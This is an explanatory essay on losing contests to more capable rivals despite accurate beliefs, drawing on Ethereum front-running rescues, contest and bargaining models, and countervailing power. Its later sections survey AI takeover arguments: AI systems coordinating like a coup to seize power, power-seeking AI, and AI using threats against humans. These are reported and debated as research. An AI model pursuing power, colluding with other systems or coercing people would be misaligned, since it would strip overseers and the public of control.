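# Losing to a more capable competitor despite accurate beliefs about the contest

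## What it means to lose a contest one understands

A competitor can know who the rival is, what it wants, how it will probably act and what the odds are, and still lose because the rival is more capable. A slow trader may know that faster ones will reach the exchange first, and a bidder may know that the other side has the larger budget. Economists study contests of this kind in auctions and bargaining, and computer scientists study them in electronic markets, where people increasingly compete with faster software. Disclosure and advice, which help someone who has misjudged a rival, may do little for someone who judged the rival correctly but had no means of responding.

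### Two rescues in 2020

Two attempts to recover money on Ethereum, a few weeks apart, illustrate the difference. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it also runs small programs called smart contracts. In 2020, a transaction normally waited in a public queue, called the mempool, and took effect only after a miner put it into a block. Miners assembled a block roughly every 13 seconds and decided the order of the transactions in it. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Ferreira Torres, Camino and State, 2021) reports that 95% of miners sorted transactions by the fee offered. Anyone could therefore read a waiting transaction and get ahead of it by offering a higher fee. Doing this at the sender's expense is called front-running.

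Most front-running bots looked for particular kinds of trade, but a generalised front-runner looks for any pending transaction that makes money. It runs the transaction on its own machine, replaces the sender's address with its operator's, and submits the copy with a higher fee.

Dan Robinson, of the investment firm Paradigm, had heard about these bots before he lost to one. Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* recounts how, in August 2020, someone mistakenly sent about $12,000 of liquidity tokens, which are claims on a share of a trading pool, to the pool's own contract on the exchange Uniswap. Robinson realised that anyone could cash them in, because the contract's "burn" function redeemed whatever tokens the contract held and paid the proceeds to an address the caller chose. Nobody had taken the money in about eight hours, but a transaction that called the function would reveal the opportunity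 to every bot watching the mempool.

So Robinson, a colleague named Georgios Konstantopoulos and several engineers tried to hide the call. They wrote two contracts, the first of which would call the burn function only after being activated by the second. If a bot tried out the retrieving transaction by itself, the transaction would fail and there would be nothing worth copying. Both transactions had to get into the same block, before a bot could work through them in sequence. But Infura, the service that relayed the team's transactions, kept rejecting the retrieving one because it would fail without the activating one. After several attempts, the team writes, "the time pressure got to us, and we got sloppy". The retrieving transaction ended up in a later block than the activating one. Within seconds of its reaching the mempool, someone else had made the call and taken the money.

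The second rescue involved 800 times as much money. *Escaping the Dark Forest*, a joint account by the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun and others who took part, describes a contract belonging to a project called Lien Finance. The contract held over 25,000 ether, then worth about $9.6 million, and a bug let anyone create its tokens for free and exchange them for the ether. The account dates samczsun's discovery of the bug to the night of 15 September 2020. Sending a rescue transaction through the mempool risked a repeat of what had happened to Robinson, and a public warning would have shown attackers where to look.

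The researcher had read Robinson's account, which recommended Scott Bigelow, and contacted him. Bigelow had taken part in the first attempt and had since written a script for fooling the bots, but he had tested it with only $200 and did not want to trust it with millions. The group chose to go around the mempool instead. That meant showing the plan to a miner, so the group first contacted Lien's anonymous developers through the firms that had audited their code, and got the developers' consent. Tina Zhen, a member of the group, then contacted someone she knew at SparkPool, a mining pool, which is a group of miners who combine their computing power. SparkPool had a half-built feature for accepting transactions directly and mining them without broadcasting them first. Its developers finished the feature in two hours and then fixed bugs.

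The rescuers sent four transactions only to SparkPool. They waited about 15 blocks, a little over three minutes, for SparkPool to mine a block containing the transactions. No bot interfered, and the transactions gave Lien enough tokens to empty its own contract, which it did.

Both teams held the same accurate beliefs about the bots, but only the second had a miner who would cooperate. The comparison is imperfect, though. Robinson and Konstantopoulos blamed themselves as well as the bots. They thought that with better scripts, or their own node instead of Infura, they could probably have got both transactions into one block. Nobody knows whether the disguise would then have held. The second team also had the benefit of the first team's post-mortem, in which Robinson and Konstantopoulos advised anyone who knew a miner to skip the mempool, so part of the difference between the two nights was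 knowledge. But they added in the same sentence that they knew no miner themselves, and only someone who did could use the advice. The private route also relied entirely on SparkPool's being reliable and honest, as Ferreira Torres and colleagues point out, because the pool could read the transactions that the bots could not.

Sending a transaction privately took a night of calls in 2020 but has since become routine. Specialised firms called builders now assemble more than 95% of blocks, a job miners used to do, according to *Becoming Immutable* (2025), and MetaMask, a popular wallet, routes its users' transactions privately by default. Private routing still leaks, however. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports 30,607 attacks over three years on Ethereum trades that had never entered the public mempool.

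### Accurate beliefs and four kinds of capability

A competitor has accurate beliefs about a contest if they are right about the rival's identity, aims, abilities and likely moves, and about their own chances. They need not know the best reply. Robinson's team met this standard because they expected bots to copy a plain transaction and knew their disguise might fail.

Capability, as opposed to knowledge of the contest, comes in four kinds that often work together. The first is speed, which is how soon a competitor can observe, decide and act. A person cannot read the mempool, find a profitable transaction and outbid it within seconds, so front-runners use programs. In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built such a program to find out how extensively transactions could be copied. It runs the victim's transaction, identifies the accounts that profit and replaces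 them with the attacker's own. If the victim's contract accepts commands only from its owner, the program copies the contract without that check. The whole process took 0.07 seconds on average, while blocks were about 13 seconds apart.

The program has no model of what the victim is trying to do. It cannot invent a profitable transaction either, and needs somebody else's to copy. A front-runner of this type beats people who understand the situation far better than it does, and it makes its money out of their understanding. (The authors note that a defender could use the same program to copy a theft in progress, get to the funds first and return them.)

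Money is the second kind. Where miners order transactions by fee, whoever can pay more goes first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Phil Daian and colleagues, describes bots bidding against one another for the same opportunity, with the first transaction in the block collecting all the revenue. Even there, money alone was not enough. In one auction the paper reconstructs, the miner had settled the contents of the winning block by about the fifth second, but bots kept bidding after the opportunity was gone.

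Coordination is the ability to get several parties to act together in time. The second rescue needed it most, because it brought together security researchers, auditors, Lien's developers and a mining pool within about seven hours. Skill is the ability to find good moves and carry them out. Robinson had never deployed a contract to Ethereum before that night and had to recruit people who had.

Losses of this kind can look like the results of deception, persuasion or error. Deception gives the victim false beliefs, as when a seller hides a defect or a bidder poses as somebody else. Persuasion changes what a person wants or will accept, so someone talked into a bad deal may have had every relevant fact. The bots deceived nobody, and nobody persuaded Robinson's team of anything. Error is harder to rule out. A person can misjudge the odds without any help from the rival, or judge them well and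 then execute badly, and Robinson's team says it made a mistake of execution in the first rescue.

Two hypothetical changes help classify a loss. The first corrects every false belief the loser held about the contest but leaves the loser's means as they were. If this would have prevented the loss, it was a loss of information. The second leaves the loser's beliefs as they were but adds speed, money, allies or skill. If only this second change would have prevented the loss, it was a loss of capability. In many real cases, including the first rescue, either change would have helped somewhat.

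### What information is worth

Decision theory puts a number on the first of those changes. Let *a* be an action, θ the unknown state of the world, and *u*(*a*, θ) the resulting payoff. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, writes the best expected payoff open to a decision-maker with beliefs μ as

V(μ) = max over *a* of E_μ[*u*(*a*, θ)].

A piece of information moves the decision-maker from initial beliefs μ₀ to new beliefs μ, which depend on what the information turns out to be. Its value is the average best payoff after learning it, minus the best payoff without it:

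value of information = E[V(μ)] − V(μ₀).

Information that would never change the action is worth nothing by this measure, however true or interesting it is.

Suppose that a contest has a prize of 100 and costs 20 to enter. The rival is strong or weak with equal probability. Against a strong rival the entrant wins 10% of the time, and against a weak one 70%. Someone who cannot tell which rival is waiting does best to enter, and expects

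½ × (10 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 20.

Now let the entrant learn the rival's strength beforehand. Against a weak rival the choice is the same. Against a strong one it is better to stay out and get 0 than to enter and expect −10. The expected payoff becomes

½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25.

The information is worth 5, all of which comes from staying out of contests the entrant would probably lose. The entrant's chance of beating a strong rival is still 10%.

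Suppose instead that the entrant learns nothing but becomes more capable, so that the chance against a strong rival rises from 10% to 50%. Entering now yields

½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 40,

a gain of 20, four times what the information brought. Telling this stronger entrant who the rival is would add nothing further, because entering pays in both cases.

The ratio of four to one is a product of the numbers chosen. A higher entry cost shifts the balance:

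| Entry cost | Neither | Information only | Capability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At a cost of 50, the two improvements are worth the same. At 60, the extra capability is worth nothing by itself, since even the improved entrant only breaks even on average, whereas information still lets the entrant identify weak rivals. So the example does not prove that capability generally matters more than information. It does show that information about a rival can help people choose which contests to enter even when it does not change the odds, which is valuable when entry is expensive and optional.

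If the entrant in the first example had to compete regardless, knowing the rival's strength would have zero value, because it couldn't change the entrant's decision. Whitmeyer proves more generally that removing options never raises the value of information across the board, for every signal and every starting belief, unless either the removed options or all the remaining ones were inferior from the outset. Robinson's team was nearly forced to compete. Leaving the tokens alone meant leaving them for the next person who noticed, so an accurate warning about bots gave the team little reason to stay away.

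Knowing more about a rival can also hurt a competitor when the rival reacts to that knowledge. Information never hurts a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains why this fails between competitors, using two manufacturers who each decide how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production is free. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower now knows the leader's output and responds optimally, yet earns 7 less than before. The leader produces more because it knows that the follower will see its output and cut back, and the follower cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has seen.

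### Whether a loss of skill is really ignorance

One objection to separating skill from knowledge is that the weaker player in a chess game still loses through ignorance. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, and the weaker one usually knows who is stronger. But a player who also knew the best move in every position would never turn a drawn game into a lost one. On this view, having "accurate beliefs" seems like a demanding condition only because it leaves out beliefs about which move is best.

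The objection is right about skill. If the unknown θ in the formula is "which move is best here", then learning it can be worth the entire prize. That is a reason to distinguish knowing the contest, which includes the opponent's rating, habits and favourite openings and one's own chances, from knowing the best reply, which means being able to say what to do about them at every move, before the clock runs out. A friend who whispers the right move each turn in effect lends the player skill, and the player is as weak as before when the friend leaves. A file on the opponent helps much less. Giving the weaker side extra pieces at the start also narrows the gap, without teaching that side anything.

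The objection does not apply when the winner's advantage is speed. Ferreira Torres and colleagues give the example of a smart contract that pays a prize to whoever solves a puzzle. A user finds the solution and submits it. A bot copies the solution out of the mempool, offers a higher fee and collects the prize. The user loses despite having the answer first. The user might also know that the right response is to outbid the bot within seconds, but be unable to do it by hand.

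Speed can even produce what looks like an advantage in information. Moallemi, Pai and Robinson (2025), in *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions*, analyse bidders who can wait slightly longer than others before committing to a bid. A trader who decides a few milliseconds later may have seen prices move on another exchange, and can profit at the expense of one who had to decide earlier. The later trader knows more, but no adviser could have given the earlier trader the same information in time, because the price had not yet moved when that trader had to act.

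A bidder with 80 to spend who faces a rival willing to pay 100 can know both figures and know that the best reply is to drop out or spend the 80 elsewhere. Doing so saves the bidder some trouble and perhaps some money, but the bidder still loses the auction.

Coordination falls somewhere between. Some of what the second rescue team had was ordinary information, such as whom to call at SparkPool. But a stranger with the same phone number would still have had to persuade a roomful of developers to trust the team and finish an untested feature that day. Zhen had worked with SparkPool's co-founder, who offered the pool's help before he knew which contract was in danger.

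## The view that capability decides and information adds little

One view is that the more capable side usually wins, and that the weaker side gains little from understanding the situation. Some of the support comes from economists, who have proved that lower costs or an earlier move still put one side ahead in simplified games where both sides know everything relevant. Some comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who argue that people could lose power to AI systems even if they saw it coming. Their argument also depends on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and how people will use them.

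### Contests of effort

When two firms lobby for the same licence, both pay for their lobbying but only one gets the licence. Economists often model such a rivalry as a Tullock contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as in a raffle where each unit of effort counts as one ticket.

Suppose the prize is worth 1. The weaker side exerts effort *x* at a cost of 1 per unit, and its rival exerts effort *y* at a lower cost of *c* per unit. Both know the prize and both costs. Their expected gains are

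weaker side: *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

rival: *y*/(*x* + *y*) − *cy*.

Each side adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Setting the derivative of each gain to zero gives

*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1 and *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x*/*y* = *c*, so the weaker side wins with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). Its expected gain, net of effort, is *c*²/(1 + *c*)².

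In an equal contest *c* is 1, so each side wins half the time and keeps 25% of the prize's value on average after its spending. If the rival's costs are a quarter of the weaker side's, the weaker side wins 20% of the time and keeps 4%. Both sides spend 16% of the prize's value, but the rival gets four times as much effort for it.

Now suppose the weaker side wrongly believes that the rival's costs equal its own. It exerts 0.25 units of effort instead of 0.16. If the rival sticks to its 0.64 units, the mistaken side actually wins more often, 28% of the time, but it overspends and keeps only 3.1% of the prize. If the rival knows about the mistake and adjusts, the mistaken side merely breaks even. Correcting the belief is therefore worth somewhere between 1% and 4% of the prize, whereas bringing the weaker side's costs down to the rival's would be worth 21%. (As in the earlier example, an entry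 fee would make the information more useful.)

How badly the weaker side does also depends on how closely winning follows effort. Some versions of the contest raise each side's effort to a power *m* before working out the shares. With *m* = ½, luck matters more, and a side with four times its rival's costs wins a third of the time. In an all-pay auction, the opposite extreme, the greater effort always wins. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own plan, the same weaker side stays out three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks its effort at random. It wins one contest in eight and gains nothing on average.

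The stronger side's advantage does not depend on Tullock's formula. *Success in contests* proves, for a broader class of contests, that a large enough cost advantage always brings greater success. Even a small advantage does so if it is "homogeneous", for example when one side's costs are a fixed fraction of the other's. Spreading the contest over several fronts does not necessarily help the weaker side either. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies rivals who fight several Tullock contests at once, where, for instance, the prize goes to whoever wins the majority. It shows that each player spreads its effort evenly if *m* is no greater than 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of fronts. With three fronts and *m* = ½, a side whose costs are four times its rival's would win each front a third of the time but a majority of them only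 26% of the time.

None of this makes defeat certain. The weaker side's chance in the simple contest falls to 1% only if its rival's costs are 1/99 of its own. Someone also has to measure the costs before the formula can give the odds.

### Seeing a move too late to change it

A competitor can also come out behind when costs are equal, because the other moved first. The two manufacturers described earlier, one of whom earned less after seeing the other's output, were playing what economists call a Stackelberg game. To derive the result in general form, let the price be *P* = 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output, and let production cost nothing. If the first firm produces *q*₁ and the second *q*₂, the second earns

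*q*₂(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂),

which is highest when *q*₂ = (1 − *q*₁)/2.

If the firms choose at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition, each has to be giving its best reply to the other. Both produce 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. If instead the first firm chooses early and the second sees its output, the first can work out the reply in advance. It earns

*q*₁(1 − *q*₁ − (1 − *q*₁)/2) = *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/2,

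which is highest when *q*₁ = 1/2. The follower replies with 1/4 and the price drops to 1/4. The leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16, which is 44% less than the follower would have earned had both chosen at once.

The follower makes no mistake in this game. If it produced 1/3 after the leader had produced 1/2, it would earn only 1/18. But if the leader knew beforehand that the follower would produce 1/3 whatever the leader did, the leader would do best to produce 1/3 as well, and the follower would earn 1/9 again.

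Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a bargainer can gain in the same way, by letting the other side see him make a move he cannot undo. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows it, and the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. More information would not help the seller, since the tactic only works if the seller knows about the bet.

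Schelling then imagines a society where the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever makes a firm offer first wins, so the outcome depends on speed. If they bargain by post, they may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and the sale fails. A bargainer who can't be reached has an advantage in this case, because he can't be deterred by a commitment he hasn't heard about.

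But Schelling only partly supports the view that capability decides. He thought intelligence, money and military strength are often disadvantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as stubborn as someone who really is, and a government too weak to collect its taxes may get aid that a stronger one would not. An informed opponent can also sometimes undo a badly made commitment cheaply. The seller of the house, for example, could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing.

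### Whether a blurred view protects the follower

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, raised a more basic objection to the standard model, which assumes that the second player sees the first player's choice perfectly. Bagwell found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the observation contains even slight noise.

For example, suppose both firms expect the leader to produce 1/2, and the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is occasionally wrong, so that any report could follow any output. If the report says 3/8, the follower, sure of the leader's plan, puts the difference down to error and still produces 1/4. But then the leader can cut its output to 3/8 without the follower responding, and earn 9/64 instead of 8/64, so it has no reason to keep to the plan. The only fixed outputs that neither firm would gain by changing are 1/3 each, the same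 as if the firms had chosen at the same time.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If the players may randomise, the game Bagwell analysed always has another equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. A leader who sometimes varies its choice gives the follower a reason to take reports of that choice seriously. A slower competitor may therefore not be able to protect itself by watching its rival slightly less carefully. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, similarly found that with more players, apart from special cases, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise can still be approximated in equilibrium when the noise is small.

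*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on which equilibrium people reach, using four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of differing quality. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players. So a slightly unclear view of the leader's move probably won't save a follower, though being unable to see the move at all would, provided the leader knew this.

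### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI might obtain a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The book compares people facing such an AI to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the concept is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be inadequate today.

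Bostrom does see one advantage for humans, who move first because they build the system. In a Stackelberg game, the leading firm profits from moving first because its rival has to take the leader's output as given. Designers would have the same kind of advantage only if the AI could not later undo their choices.

More recent authors also apply the concept to countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that alone possesses AI able to outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The paper defines a decisive strategic advantage as being able to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with this advantage could shut down every other AI programme, by threats or military force, and so make its lead permanent. Governments could lose in this way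 while knowing exactly what was happening.

By definition, whoever has a decisive strategic advantage can defeat everyone else. Schelling criticized the term "bargaining power" on similar grounds, as he thought it harmless only if it meant that the winners are those who win. The argument therefore depends on the forecast that somebody will obtain such an advantage, which is much disputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is "not at all clear" that one will be possible, although foreign governments may fear it anyway.

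*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that capability decides the contest. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. Leads will tend to stay small if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. They could grow if each generation of AI finds better algorithms for the next, though nobody knows how long that would continue. A country that expected to fall behind might also turn to sabotage or a military strike. Accurate beliefs would then matter a good deal, because the weaker country would know to act while it still could.

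### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that the outcome of a contest with a much more intelligent rival can be easier to predict than the rival's moves. Yudkowsky says he is too weak at chess to tell a world champion's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, and would guess the same next move for either. He would still expect Garry Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can expect to arrive there without being able to predict each turn. Both predictions rely on knowing what the other person is trying to do and believing that they can do it.

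Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, extends this argument with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly what Deep Blue would do could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player can therefore have accurate beliefs about such an opponent's aims and strength, and about the likely result, but can predict its moves only roughly. Information precise enough to prevent the loss would amount to the skill the weaker player lacks.

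Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than either of them, whose moves they could not predict but which they could easily predict would beat them. They say that as an AI system acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions likewise become harder to foresee, but it becomes easier to foresee that it will get what it was aiming for. The book's chapter on conflict with such a system is titled "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6* provides further reading.

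One can predict that a rival will reach its goal without knowing how, provided it is known to be able to overcome any resistance it will meet. But a reader who commented on the 2008 essay pointed out that confidence in Kasparov comes from his record of beating ordinary masters. Stockfish also has a record, in a game with fixed rules where both players start with the same pieces and see the whole board. No AI has a record of contests against humanity as a whole, and people would begin such a contest with most of the resources. The chess examples therefore do not establish the forecast that an AI could win one.

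### How people who see the danger could still lose power

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems run factories, data centres and most investment firms, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thought that if all of these systems wanted to take power from humans, they would quite likely succeed. He expected this to be true even in futures that turn out well, where the systems could take over but would not try.

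In Christiano's account, the danger comes from AI systems acting together. A system misbehaving alone would achieve little, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. But if each system expected the rest to join in, joining would be a reasonable strategy for all of them. Christiano compares this to a coup, which nobody wants to start alone. A war could trigger joint misbehavior by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. So could a series of smaller failures, if they led more systems to expect that humans would lose control.

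Christiano put the probability of outcomes of this kind in the "tens of percent" and did not consider them very likely. He thought people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system had turned on them in early 2023. People in his scenario also lack knowledge as well as capability, since few of them still understand the most important parts of the economy.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) deals more directly with people who do understand the danger. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious organisations will know that existing AI systems are prone to seek power in some circumstances, and that people will use the systems anyway. A company or government that deploys a risky system gets the profit or military benefit while everyone shares the risk, and those that hold back may lose out to competitors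 that deploy.

Carlsmith illustrates how strong the temptation could be by imagining chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory, where they can design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be intense, and a candidate who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it. Carlsmith's other example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. In both examples, the main thing people lack is a way to restrain one another, and better information about the danger would not provide it.

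Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Some of the steps draw on theory, but most are forecasts:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% | Forecast of AI progress |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Forecast of which abilities useful work will require |
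| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Theory about power and goals, plus a forecast about training methods |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The same theory, plus a forecast of how cautious people will be |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | Forecast of who would win |
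| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | Judgement about value |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He considered the numbers rough, and found that low-end guesses for the steps gave a total of about 0.1% and high-end guesses gave about 40%.

The third and fourth steps draw on instrumental convergence, the theory that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the theoretical support for this theory. Even if the theory is right, it is about whether an AI would compete with people for power, not whether it would win.

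Only the fifth step is about winning, and Carlsmith gave it a 40% probability. So he thought people would more likely than not avoid permanent defeat, even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. He expected serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He also expected that an AI trying to gain more power by hacking would face the security measures of its own time, some run by other AI systems. And he noted that a system that outperformed the best individual workers might still not outperform the best human organisations using the best available technology.

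## The view that the weaker side can match its rival

A weaker competitor can sometimes become more capable by copying a rival's methods, hiring help or joining with others. Workers form unions, small shops buy their stock together, and people who negotiate badly hire lawyers. None of them needs to learn anything new about the rival to do this. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how well such measures restrain powerful companies, and writers on artificial intelligence have made similar arguments about people who face capable AI systems.

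### Unions and large buyers

Economists had long expected competition to restrain powerful firms, since a seller who overcharged would lose customers to another seller. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in industries with only a few large firms, the restraint came mainly from organised workers and large customers on the other side of the market. He called this "countervailing power", and reprinted the chapter about it in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001).

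Galbraith's clearest example was steel. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked 12-hour days and 72-hour weeks, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. They knew how strong their employers were, but a steelworker had to have work and usually couldn't move away to find it, so this knowledge was of little use to him alone. Galbraith thought the companies' power had created the steelworkers' union, because it gave workers a reason to organise and gave the companies profits that an organised workforce could demand a share of.

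Large retailers had the same two motives. A chain store could threaten to make a product itself, or offer one manufacturer all its business in return for a lower price. More often, it kept the manufacturer unsure whether another order would come. Galbraith also listed exceptions. House builders were too small to bargain with their suppliers, and during inflation, when sellers have plenty of customers, even a big buyer has little to threaten them with. In 2001, he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

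Buyers can get a lower price by negotiating together, even if no one learns anything new. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, describes a family of models in which one supplier bargains separately with each buyer. Suppose three shops each want one unit of a product, worth 10 to each shop, and the supplier's first unit costs 2 to make, the second 4 and the third 6. Each shop assumes the other two will buy, so it negotiates over the third unit. Selling that unit creates a gain of 10 − 6 = 4, and if the shop and the supplier split the gain equally, the shop pays 8. If the shops negotiate together, they bargain over all three units. The gain is then 30 − 12 = 18, and an equal split gives a total price of 21, or 7 each. If every unit cost the same to make, negotiating together would not change the price.

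The evidence is mixed. Snyder reports that studies of drug and hospital purchasing found discounts for large buyers only where several suppliers competed for their business. Size alone didn't bring a discount from a single supplier, which is where a buyer most needs help.

George Stigler criticised Galbraith's theory in 1954, and Snyder describes it as still controversial. Much of the dispute is about whether countervailing power removes monopoly profits or only divides them differently. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, argues that a strong buyer and a strong seller share an interest in charging the public a monopoly price and splitting the proceeds. She cites studies in which hospitals charged less where health insurers were more concentrated, and others in which patients' premiums rose anyway. Dobson and Waterson (1997), in *Countervailing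 Power and Consumer Prices*, found in a theoretical model that fewer, stronger retailers lower shop prices only if customers regard the shops as very close substitutes. Gaudin (2017), using a more general model, also found that retailers' savings usually don't reach their customers.

These objections are strong against countervailing power as a substitute for competition, but weaker against the claim that people can improve their own position by pooling what they have. The steelworkers organised for their own benefit rather than to make steel cheaper, and Alexander herself says that countervailing power reliably benefits those allowed to exercise it.

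### Taylor's symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a more abstract result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Suppose players compete for shares of a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike, so that if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares. The best actions may depend on a fact that nobody knows. Taylor shows that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. To do this, the coalition needs to know the other side's strategy.

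To prove this, suppose that 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last. Each of the 99 independently follows the same strategy as the lone player, including any randomisation. Since the rules treat everyone alike and all 100 use the same strategy, each can expect 1% of the total, so the coalition can expect 99%. Even if the lone player understands the world far better, that brings no advantage if the others can copy a strategy based on that understanding. The coalition's members don't have to coordinate. If the minority has more than one player, the coalition divides into groups of the minority's size, and players only have to coordinate within their own group.

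A majority cannot always get a share proportional to its size. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour share $100. Two of them agree to choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, one of the two allies takes everything. The best the three can do is split two against one, which gives each side $50. So 60% of the players get only half the money. They can form one pair to match the rival pair, but the person left over wins nothing. Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly half, because 60% is more than ½ but less than ⅔.

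Taylor also points out that the theorem is difficult to apply to real contests, because what someone should do to gain resources depends on where they are and what they have. If a rival buys a particular mine, the coalition may not be able to buy the same one, so it would have to copy the rival's way of choosing what to buy. It isn't obvious how to infer that from watching the rival.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

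*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies Taylor's argument to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the long-term future. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it means using a strategy that would have been open to one's opponent. The humans can do this without spying on the AI, provided they can plan as well as it does.

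The argument needs several premises:

- Humans begin with nearly all the resources.
- Equal resources offer equal opportunities, whoever owns them.
- Humans can find strategies as good as the AI's, which in practice means having equally capable AI systems that do what people want.
- Those strategies yield flexible influence, meaning influence that people can use later for whatever they decide they want.
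- The contest is over shares of a total that neither side can threaten to destroy.
- Humans are as willing as the AI to spend their resources on long-term influence.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers failure to align AI systems the most important. If people can build clever AI systems but can't make them serve human aims, then an AI's best strategy may be to build more clever AI, which people cannot usefully copy. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that humans who had solved this problem, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share. He was more worried that people would fail to solve it and deploy unaligned systems anyway, in which case he expected those systems to get most of the resources. The argument therefore supports the view that an existing majority can keep its share, but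 is of little use to people who have already handed control of their factories and investments to systems they cannot trust.

Threats are another problem. People need food, air and a working ecosystem, and an AI that needs none of these could threaten to release a plague. Christiano also imagined a world where 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, a tactic the other 99% can't copy because they would lose too much by carrying it out. He had no firm view of how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal". Persuasion creates a similar weakness. If an AI does whatever its user wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what the user wants, and people may be unwilling to protect themselves by avoiding conversation.

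The last premise fails if people would rather spend their money on living well. Suppose the AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining influence while humans devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total effort and might end up with about that share of the influence. Christiano thought this would be a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back, for instance by taxing savings.

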